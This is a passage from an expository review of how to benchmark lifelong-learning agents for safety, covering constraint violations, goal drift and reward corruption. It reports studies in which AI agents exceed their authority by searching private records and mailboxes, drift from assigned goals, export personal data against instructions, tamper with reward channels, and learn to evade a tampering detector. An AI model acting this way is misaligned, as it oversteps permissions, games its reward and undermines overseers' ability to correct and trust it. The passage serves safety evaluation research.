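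Several options fall between these two. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) lists chance constraints, which limit the probability of a violation, and risk-sensitive constraints, which limit how bad the worst cases are. The same log can satisfy one kind of constraint and violate another. Suppose the household robot tips no mugs on 95 evenings out of 100, one mug on each of four evenings, and six mugs on the remaining evening.

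The agent has tipped 10 mugs in 100 evenings, so it meets a soft limit of 0.1 per evening on average and a chance constraint that allows accidents on at most 5% of evenings. But it tipped an average of two mugs on the worst 5% of evenings, which breaks a risk-sensitive limit of one, and it broke any hard limit with the first mug. Benchmark designers have to state which kind of constraint they are testing before anyone sees the log. The choice matters especially at task boundaries, because an agent could easily have one very bad week and still meet a soft limit averaged over a year.

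An engineer can also turn a soft limit into a hard one. LILAC+, the method Tomashevskiy tested on a simulated motorway merge, tracks how much of an allowed total is left and, in its simplest form, divides that by the number of steps remaining. If a robot arm may tilt a mug by a total of 1,000 degrees over 500 steps, its limit starts at 2 degrees per step. If it uses 600 degrees in the first 100 steps, it has 400 degrees left for 400 steps, and the limit drops to 1 degree per step. For accidents that happen all at once, the conversion becomes a complete ban. A limit of six tipped mugs a year works out to far less than one mug per step, so the rule would forbid even the first accident.

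In the hardest driving test, an unconstrained agent averaged 165.1 violations, an agent with fixed limits averaged 4.8, and LILAC+ averaged 1.6. LILAC+ also received 8% less reward than the agent with fixed limits, so more cautious driving may account for some of the improvement.

LILAC+ uses a filter that replaces a proposed action with a safer one when the action would break a limit. This is sensible engineering, but it makes it harder to measure whether the learned policy still follows the rule, because the policy could forget it completely while the filter went on blocking its mistakes. A tester should count how often the filter steps in and, in a forked copy of the agent, see what the policy does with the filter switched off.

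### Changes that nobody announces

Coursey and colleagues told their agents when the task changed because they wanted to test learning rather than change detection. EWC needs this information to store the weights and calculate the springs at the end of a task. A robot gets no such signal when a resident buys a lower coffee table. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual changes to require less adaptation but to be harder to detect.

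LILAC+ has a component for detecting changes, but in the experiments it read the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise directly from the simulator, so in effect it was still given the changes.

The follow-up method that Tomashevskiy published in September 2026 addresses a situation closer to what a deployed agent would face. It uses a short series of steps at the start of each episode to infer the driving conditions, then forecasts how they will develop over at least ten further episodes. It sets a safety margin based on these forecasts and rejects planned manoeuvres that would violate it. The method substantially reduced collisions and generally also worked on road layouts not used in training.

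The method still assumes that conditions change only between episodes and that they follow a pattern the agent can learn to predict. A household would violate both assumptions, for example if the resident moves the table while the robot is crossing the room.

In this work, a violation occurs when the distance to the nearest car falls below a safe distance that depends on speed. This definition is worth copying because it stays the same whatever limits the method sets for itself, so the method can't improve its score by relaxing them.

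A benchmark can measure how much an agent depends on announcements by running two copies of it from just before a change and announcing the change to only one. If breakages peak at one mug a week with the announcement and five without, most of the harm comes from the agent not knowing that something has changed. A tester who announced every change would miss this harm.

### A rule built into the parameters

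An older approach removes unsafe policies from the set the agent can choose from. Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, described their algorithm as the first safe lifelong learner of its type. It represents the policy for each task $t$ as a list of parameters $\alpha_t$, which it builds from components shared by all the tasks. The designers supply a matrix $A_t$ and a vector $b_t$, and a policy counts as safe if

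$$A_t\,\alpha_t \le b_t.$$

In each round, the agent first learns without the constraint. The algorithm then moves the result to a suitable point within the safe region, for every task the agent has seen so far.

Bou Ammar and colleagues tested this on simulated springs, poles balanced on carts and four-rotor drones, using ten variants of each. On the drones, their algorithm produced parameters within the safe region after one observation of a task (50 runs of 150 steps). Two algorithms without the constraint needed 545 and 510 observations. Bou Ammar and colleagues also proved that their algorithm's total shortfall in performance relative to the best fixed parameters grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

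If the algorithm works as intended, later learning can't cause forgetting that pushes an earlier task's policy out of its safe region. But the experiments checked whether the parameters stayed in a region the designers had labelled safe, and did not count crashes or other harm. For a drone with a few parameters, engineers may be able to work out which values are dangerous. Nobody knows how to specify the weights of a large neural network so that the agent never tips a mug, so a benchmark for such agents has to measure what they do.

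### Language-model agents

Developers often adapt language-model agents after release, for example by training a coding agent on a company's own software or giving it the company's rules. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that such harmless changes can make unsafe behaviour accessible again while the agent stays as useful as before or becomes more useful. According to the paper, a refusal or a filter only suppresses unsafe behaviour at a narrow point. More durable safety would require changing the agent's internal workings so that safe behaviour survives a range of ordinary updates.

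The paper proposes testing safety, usefulness and tool use before and after each adaptation, and reporting how much safety remains in each category. SEABench already compares agents before and after learning. Reporting by category matters because an average can hide a loss in one category. Suppose an agent initially refuses 45 of 50 requests to delete files without permission and 45 of 50 requests to reveal passwords. After adaptation, it refuses all 50 deletion requests but only 35 of the password requests. Total refusals have only fallen from 90 to 85, but the agent now reveals passwords three times as often.

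Constraints can also fail within a single task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within their authority during tasks with many steps. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact details it needs. It still looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft, although nobody has attacked it or told it to do this.

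The benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with an authorised way to finish and a tempting shortcut. The agent's tool results include remarks that make the shortcut seem natural but contain no instruction to take it. An agent counts as exceeding its authority if it makes a tool call on a fixed list of forbidden calls. These calls involve using data or tools it wasn't entitled to, widening the task, or carrying on after it should have stopped. Another language model judges whether the agent completed the task.

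Among 13 models, those that completed more tasks generally exceeded their authority more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its tasks and exceeded its authority in 57% of runs. Llama-4-Maverick did so in only 3% of runs, but completed just 27% of its tasks. This is the same problem as with CPPO-PID, since an agent that does little has few chances to break a rule.

Cao and colleagues address this by also reporting the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and stays within its authority. That share was 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25% for Llama-4-Maverick. They also report the success rate among runs without a violation, which was 93% and 26%, respectively. Safe Continual World could use the same joint score by counting episodes in which the arm finishes its task without tipping the mug. CPPO-PID, which has a success rate of 0.01, could then score at most 0.01.

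These violation rates don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. People who checked 20 of the tasks found a workable authorised route in only 70% of them. But for 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one run across eight models finished the task without a violation, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable.

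The models' weights did not change during these tests, so the results show that agents break limits over many steps, but not that learning makes them more likely to do so. To test the effect of learning with the benchmark, a tester could run the tasks on a copy of a new agent, let the original accumulate six months of notes and skills, and then run the same tasks on a copy of the older agent. The comparison should focus on tasks that both copies complete. If the older agent looks through more mailboxes to complete the same email tasks, its experience has weakened the constraint.

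## Testing whether the agent's goals have changed

An agent can respect every constraint and still stop pursuing what its owner wants. Nobody can yet determine a large neural network's goals from its weights, so a benchmark has to define value drift in terms of behaviour. An agent's values have drifted if its choices have changed in situations where the intended goal and a rival goal require different actions, it is still able to do what the intended goal requires, and nobody approved the change.

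### Why ordinary scores miss it

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can score highly in training while pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

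In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one example, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour on the training levels, so no score from those levels could have shown which goal the agent had learned.

In general, a situation fails to distinguish a rival goal from the intended one if every policy that is best for the rival is also best for the intended goal (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*). If scores run from 0 to 1 and only a share $\alpha$ of situations distinguish the two goals, an agent that pursues the rival perfectly everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ from its average score.

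For the household robot, that loss could easily be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in its marks. If keeping the floors clear conflicts with the resident's wishes on one evening in 200, and the robot's mark drops from 5 to 1 that evening, its average mark falls by only 0.02. A robot that pursued high marks for their own sake wouldn't show any drop.

The CoinRun agent's goal did not drift, because it had probably been to move right all along. A tester who first moved the coin after six months of deployment might wrongly conclude that the goal had changed during that time, when the fault was there on the first day. The separating tests therefore have to begin before deployment.

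### Choosing rivals and building probes

The tester starts by listing other goals the agent could be pursuing. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that accompany success in training and are easier to learn than the real one, for example because they bring reward more often. In one of their mazes, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. A good list therefore includes useful intermediate steps, features that always accompany success, and the reward signal itself.

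Each probe should then put the agent in a situation where it would act differently under at least two of the listed goals. The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

The household robot's intended goal is to tidy the house as the resident wants. Two rival goals are to get a high mark from her each evening and to keep the floors clear. On most evenings, all three goals lead to the same work. The tester can tell them apart by using an upstairs storeroom, where the resident wants the books shelved before anything else. She can no longer manage the stairs, so the state of that room doesn't affect the mark she gives.

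| Probe | Tidy as the resident wants | Get a high mark | Keep the floors clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books on the storeroom floor, cushions out of place in the living room, time for only one job | Shelve the books | Straighten the cushions | Shelve the books |
| A half-finished jigsaw on the living-room floor, which the resident has asked to keep | Leave it | Leave it | Put it away |

The two probes together separate all three goals, though neither does so alone. A robot that straightens the cushions and leaves the jigsaw behaves as if it wanted a high mark. One that shelves the books and puts the jigsaw away behaves as if it wanted clear floors. The table leaves out tampering with the rating panel, which needs separate tests.

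This kind of drift can also go uncorrected. The robot learns from its marks, and none of them depends on the storeroom, so its training never penalises it for neglecting the books.

### Recording a baseline and ruling out other causes

Before deployment, the tester runs each probe many times and records how often the robot takes the intended action. Later the tester repeats the probes on forked copies with learning switched off.

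The baseline should include the goal the designers intended as well as the agent's early behaviour. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) illustrates the danger of using early behaviour alone. It measures drift in personas simulated by language models, comparing the values they expressed in their first two conversations with those they expressed over their whole history. A persona that departed from its assigned values in the first two conversations and then stopped changing would therefore count as stable. By the paper's stricter criterion, the share of personas that drifted ranged from only 1.9% with GPT-4o to 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the simulated population's values were still distorted compared with the intended distribution.

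Lost skill is the next thing to rule out. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for this, which asks whether the agent's path looks like the pursuit of any goal at all. For a path $\tau$, they calculate

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing goal $R$ would take that path and $\eta(R)$ is the weight given to that goal in advance. They compare the result with the probability of the same path under a mixture of policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, this gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that walked to the place where its target used to be, and 0.07 to one that had become lost. As they acknowledge, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

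A matched control is cheaper. On some evenings the resident's son visits, looks into the storeroom and tells her how it looks before she enters the mark. All three goals then recommend shelving the books, and the work takes exactly the same skills. Let $q_0$ and $q_t$ be the shares of separating probes in which the robot took the intended action at the baseline and at time $t$, and let $k_0$ and $k_t$ be the same shares for the controls. A simple drift score is

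$$D_t = (q_0 - q_t) - (k_0 - k_t).$$

Here is an invented example with 50 copies for each share. In the first month, the robot shelves the books in 46 separating probes and 48 controls. Six months later it does so in 28 separating probes and 47 controls, so

$$D_t = (0.92 - 0.56) - (0.96 - 0.94) = 0.34.$$

The robot can still shelve books upstairs but often doesn't when nobody will report on them. If the later figures were 28 and 30, $D_t$ would be 0, and the more likely explanation would be that the robot now struggles with the stairs. The control works only if the robot has learned that the son's visits affect the mark. A mark-seeking robot that hadn't learned this would neglect the books on both kinds of evening and appear to have lost a skill.

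The circumstances may also have changed. The tester can check this using the frozen first-day robot, the resident's current wishes and the log of approved updates. Drift is harder to tell from legitimate change when an agent has broad discretion. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still lack an accepted criterion for distinguishing goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence.

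With language-model agents, the length of the history alone can also affect behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) controls for this by taking snapshots of long coding sessions and asking a model the same questions after the real history and after filler text of the same length. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of what happened in the session. The benchmark studies changes in a model's persona, but the same control would work for goals.

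### Goal drift within one long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four language models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the session) gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some of the available stocks suited that goal, and the others suited a competing goal, such as profit. In some runs, emails and news articles argued for the competing goal but never instructed the agent to switch.

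The researchers first ran each agent without this pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that the agent put into suitable stocks in that baseline run and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure, the drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

When the prompt only stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other one removed most of the drift.

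In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then switch back. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase lasted 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling stocks left over from the profit phase than at avoiding new unsuitable ones, so a benchmark that counts only wrong actions will miss part of the drift.

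To look for the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of these strings. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

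A new benchmark shouldn't set negative differences to zero before averaging over runs, as this score does, because chance variation then looks like drift. An agent that is 0.1 above its baseline in half its runs and 0.1 below in the other half gets an average score of 0.05, even though it hasn't drifted. Averaging the signed differences avoids this and also shows improvement.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. All of them except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift when told to maximise profit and put under pressure for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered after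 a similar handover in a simulated emergency department, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

Some of this may not be a change of goal. After the longest handover, many models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as a form of goal drift because the prompt told the agents to use their whole budget. But GPT-5-mini had drifted under a vaguer prompt and stopped once the prompt explicitly included existing holdings, so some of its earlier drift was probably a misunderstanding. A useful control would give a new agent the same unsuitable portfolio without the history of drift. If it also failed to sell, the problem would be its skill or its instructions.

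In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in random order, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as usefulness over privacy. The code contained comments supporting the other value. The researchers also swapped the two values, and ran both versions without the comments. They did this for three pairs of values and three models, with ten runs of each experiment.

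When the instructions favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke its instructions more and more often, reaching 100% by the ninth request. It hardly ever broke them when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the more worrying direction, and in some runs it exported personal data despite an instruction to anonymise it. A benchmark should test both directions, because a test in only one can't distinguish an agent that gives in to any pressure from one that already prefers the other value.

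This experiment also had to distinguish changed goals from a lack of skill. In one test, the instructions required the agent to write certain passwords into the code, and an automatic check recorded a violation whenever they were missing. Violations rose over time for two models even without pressure, but a language-model judge that looked for deliberate violations mostly found none. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction.

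In all three studies only the context changed, so none of the agents would have carried its drift into a new session. No reward updated the models either. The experimental designs transfer well to agents that learn from reward, but the drift rates don't.

### Agents that change their memory or weights

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose changes can persist. It defines "misevolution" as harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, and tests changes to the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

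In their clearest case of changed goals, the change came from the agent's memory. A simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, saving past interactions and the customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, the researchers found that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This is the same problem as the household robot's. Serving the business and pleasing the customer usually go together, but they conflict when a customer asks for an unjustified refund.

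The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a reading of the logs. A tester could check it by forking the run just before the refund and having the customer give a low rating instead. If the later collapse disappeared, the original rating would be the likely cause. Das and colleagues similarly criticize the whole study because its before-and-after averages don't show which failures came from self-improvement and which from chance.

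A larger experiment used 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote a history in which some habit had earned good feedback, then gave the agent a request where that habit would be harmful. In one case, a medical agent with a history of successfully reassuring users told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven models, agents with these memories acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases. The same models never did so without the memories. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers chose the histories, these figures show how easily memory can mislead an agent but don't measure how often it would in normal use.

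Other results concern constraints more than goals. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it collected strategies from ordinary programming tasks and 54.4% afterwards, although its weights had not changed. The strategies also lengthened its context, and a filler control like the one in *ContextEcho* would show how much of the decline was due to the added length. In the workflow test, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after the system began generating three answers and combining them, because the combining step tended to favour more detailed and more harmful answers.

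Shao and colleagues' experiments on weight changes come closest to testing an agent that learns from reward. They had two models train for 200 steps on coding problems the models had written themselves, and tested them with harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one model trained this way, safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. The experiment shows that useful learning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't test whether the model pursues the intended goal or a rival one when the two conflict. None of these studies therefore measures value drift, in the sense used here, in an agent whose weights are updated by reward.

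### Three routes to a changed goal

Researchers have proposed three ways in which a deployed agent's goals might change. They have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

The best-supported explanation for how an agent's goals might change during deployment is that developers lose control over what it generalises from. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad habits. During deployment, the agent learns from its job, and if that job is scored by customer ratings, the agent will sometimes be rewarded for giving a pointless refund. The self-training and refund experiments both support this explanation, and the CoinRun result shows how a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. A tester can study this by placing copies of one agent in jobs with different incentives and then giving them the same probes.

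An agent might also change its goals by reflecting on them. It could come to treat its separate aims as examples of one simpler, broader aim. The household robot, which has learned to shelve books, put away toys and clear dishes, might conclude that the house should look as if nobody lived there. Unlike an agent that forgets everything overnight, a lifelong agent could save that conclusion and act on it for months. None of the experiments above tests for this kind of change, so the case for it is still theoretical. A direct test would compare two forks of an agent that do the same work, only one of which regularly writes down and revises a summary of its aims.

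Goals could spread between copies of an agent that share memories or weight updates, but the evidence is partial. Menon and colleagues found that several models continued another agent's drift, but the researchers had put that agent's history into the models' context. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* found that repeated interaction distorted a simulated population's values, but its subjects were personas, not agents performing tasks. To test spread directly, a tester could plant a changed goal in one robot of a fleet that shares notes, then probe the others. A second fleet with separate notes would be the control.

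Continual learning may also help alignment. An agent with the wrong goal can learn the right one if it is rewarded correctly in situations where the two goals lead to different actions. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough. A frozen agent can't learn from such situations after release. Developers could also correct a lifelong agent soon after a mistake, and if it stores what it learns as readable text, they can look for entries that suggest its goal is changing and delete them.

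How much continued learning helps depends on how often the agent meets situations that separate the wrong goal from the intended one, and on whether the reward is right in those situations. In two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three maze tasks, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated it from the right one. The household robot might never get the right reward, because the mark doesn't reflect the storeroom. A benchmark should therefore let $D_t$ go negative, to record when an agent's choices move towards the intended goal.

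### Can behaviour reveal a goal at all?

Behaviour alone cannot determine a unique goal. Doubling every reward in a goal leaves the best actions unchanged, and two quite different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every situation tested. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, but its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. Choices also depend on beliefs. If the household robot wrongly believes that the resident checks the storeroom, it will shelve the books there even if its only goal is a high mark.

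An agent may not have a single goal to find. The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent stood at the end wall, but the part that chose actions kept the agent moving through the wall. In an agent that keeps learning, the estimates go on shaping its actions, so this mismatch might later change its behaviour even if nothing new happens in the world.

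A benchmark needs to detect whether the agent's choices have changed on contrasts that the tester stated beforehand, and it can do this without identifying the agent's one true goal. If the robot still shelves books that someone will report on, but now straightens the cushions instead of shelving the unseen ones, the resident has a problem however we describe the robot's goals. Arike and colleagues similarly follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating an agent as having goals where this helps to predict what it does. They also asked the models to state their goals at the end of the runs, and models that drifted more were more likely to name the wrong one. Such answers are useful supporting evidence, but a model may misreport its goal.

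This reply justifies a narrower claim than "the agent's goals are unchanged", because a clean result is evidence only against the listed rivals, and only in situations like the probes. If the robot has come to prefer whatever takes the least battery power, and shelving the books takes less than straightening the cushions, the storeroom probe won't detect the change. An agent that recognises the probes could also behave well only during them. When a probe does show a change, the cause may be a new belief rather than a new goal. The tester can check this by giving a fork clear evidence about who will see the storeroom.

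The tester can also search for rival goals that nobody listed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an automated adversary pick training situations in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. The adversary generally found situations that separated the goals much more often than chance, although in one maze task it did badly when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts. The tester could run the same kind of search on forked copies, scoring them on what the resident wants instead of on the evening mark. Because the search may also find situations where the agent fails through ordinary incompetence, each new situation needs a matched control before the tester uses it as a probe.

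## Testing whether the agent corrupts its reward signal

A household robot rewarded for high ratings could tidy only what the resident sees, which the storeroom probe would detect. It could also tamper with the rating panel, and a standard benchmark can't record that. In AgarCL, for example, a program outside the arena calculates the reward, and the cell can't alter it before it reaches the learning algorithm. The reward and the benchmark score both come from the cell's mass, so an agent that did find a way to inflate that figure would appear to be doing well.

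A test for reward corruption needs a reward channel that the agent can tamper with and a true objective that the simulator records but never sends to the agent. AI Safety Gridworlds has a puzzle with both, but it restarts too soon to show any lasting effect of the corruption.

### The corrupted-reward problem

The standard formal account comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot r(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward the agent receives:

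$$\hat r(s) = C_s\big(\dot r(s)\big).$$

Where the channel works, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent sees only the observed reward $\hat r$, but the researchers judge it by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that world.

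"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves as its main result that no agent can solve reward corruption in general. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of each state $s$ changes from $\dot r(s)$ to $1 - \dot r(s)$ and the corruption function cancels the difference. The agent receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves identically.

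Suppose that over $t$ steps the best policy in the original world would earn $M$ in true reward, the worst would earn $m$, and the agent earns $G$. Its regret is $M - G$. In the mirror world the best policy earns $t - m$ and the agent earns $t - G$, so its regret there is $G - m$. The two regrets add up to

$$(M - G) + (G - m) = M - m,$$

whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. The robot in the shower can't tell whether the shower's rewards are false or whether the false ones come from baking cakes.

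Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues constructed a set of worlds with at most two corrupt states and plenty of good ones. In these worlds, even an agent that treated the received reward only as evidence about the true reward could do almost as badly as possible. Letting the agent learn about a state while it is in another one does help, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can check a state's reward from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote gives the true reward.

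Received reward can be very misleading, as Everitt and colleagues found in a small grid world without resets. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, and a corrupt tile gave a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. After a million steps, Q-learning had received an average reward of 0.92, but its average true reward was 0.009. They also tested an agent that chose at random among all the tiles above a reward threshold. With a low threshold, it received an average of 0.84 and its average true reward was 0.38, though its results varied widely between runs. A benchmark that scored received reward would have ranked Q-learning higher despite its lower true reward.

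The corrupt tile was there from the start, so the Q-learning agent found the corruption but didn't cause it. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can change the corruption over time, as it could with a panel on a kitchen wall.

### A reward made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world in which the agent can corrupt its own reward signal. The agent collects apples and receives its reward only through objects in that world. A program sets the reward by moving one of two blocks, and the agent reads it from the distance between them. The blocks obey the same physics as everything else, so the agent can push them or carry them off.

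The program places the movable block relative to the base block's original position, but the reading depends on the base's current position. If the agent shifts the movable block, only one reading changes, because the program repositions that block at the next step, whereas shifting the base makes every later reading wrong.

Kumar and colleagues measure the true return, which the agent never sees, and the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the agent read. An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried around. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent, which received advice on the long-term value of each action and considered only its next move, collected apples until its route took it close to a block, then tampered with the block.

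In several experiments the researchers had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because if it was too great, the agent never explored enough to discover that it could tamper. They therefore regard failure in REALab as a serious warning, but don't treat success there as proof that an agent is safe elsewhere. A lifelong agent has much longer to discover tampering, and a benchmark designer can make this more likely by putting the channel somewhere the agent already goes for its work. The household robot brings dishes to the kitchen every day, so a panel on the kitchen wall is a good choice.

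### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

An ordinary learner receives feedback on an action after carrying it out, so the action may alter the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action carried out from the action rated. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, asks its supervisor to rate the other, $k$, and learns only from that rating.

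Suppose that leaning on the panel adds 2 to whatever mark arrives. If the robot leans on the panel while asking about shelving books, shelving gets the undeserved bonus. Over many steps, the bonus falls on every action the robot asks about, so it gives leaning no advantage. In symbols, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest rating and $c$ the amount added by tampering. The average update to the policy $\pi$ is

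$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into two factors because $c$ depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns as if nobody had tampered.

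The researchers tested this in a REALab room with small apples worth 1 each and, behind a door, a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampered if the written and received values ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
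| Ordinary learner, reward from outside the world | 6% | 14.8 |
| Q-learning, rating of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, rating of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with its reward outside the world had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of accidental contact. Giving agents ratings that already accounted for long-term consequences, and having them consider only the next action, produced much of the improvement. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more.

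When Uesato and colleagues checked their tampering detector on an agent that hadn't trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it eventually learned a form of tampering that the detector missed, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A lifelong agent trains against any detector that affects its reward, so a benchmark should keep its detector's results away from the agent.

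Decoupled approval also has weaknesses. The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally, and it fails if an action raises only its own rating. The simulated supervisor was unusually good, because the researchers built it from a network trained on the true reward. The resident would have to rate things the robot hadn't done, which is harder than rating a room she can see.

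### Changing the person who gives the marks

The robot could also leave the panel alone and make the resident easier to please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this kind of influence in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the predicted crash.

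In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own past choices. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by 1. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is shaping its future circumstances when its designers intended it not to.

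Simple learners passed, but they often failed when population-based training was added with large populations. This method runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without this selection. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so it credited cooperation for rewards that the previous action had produced.

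This matters for any company with a fleet of learning agents. Suppose a manufacturer copied the software of its best-rated household robots to all the others every month. Even if each robot tried only to maximize that night's rating, the manufacturer would be selecting robots whose residents had become easy to please. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Rotating learners among several copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the small tests but not in the news service. A benchmark should therefore test an agent together with the tuning and selection its developer will use in deployment.

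### What a lifetime adds

In REALab, moving the base block corrupts every later reward reading until the next episode, when the blocks are put back in place. A lifelong agent's environment has no such reset, so if the robot alters the panel in April, the panel is still altered in May, and every update in between has trained the robot on false rewards.

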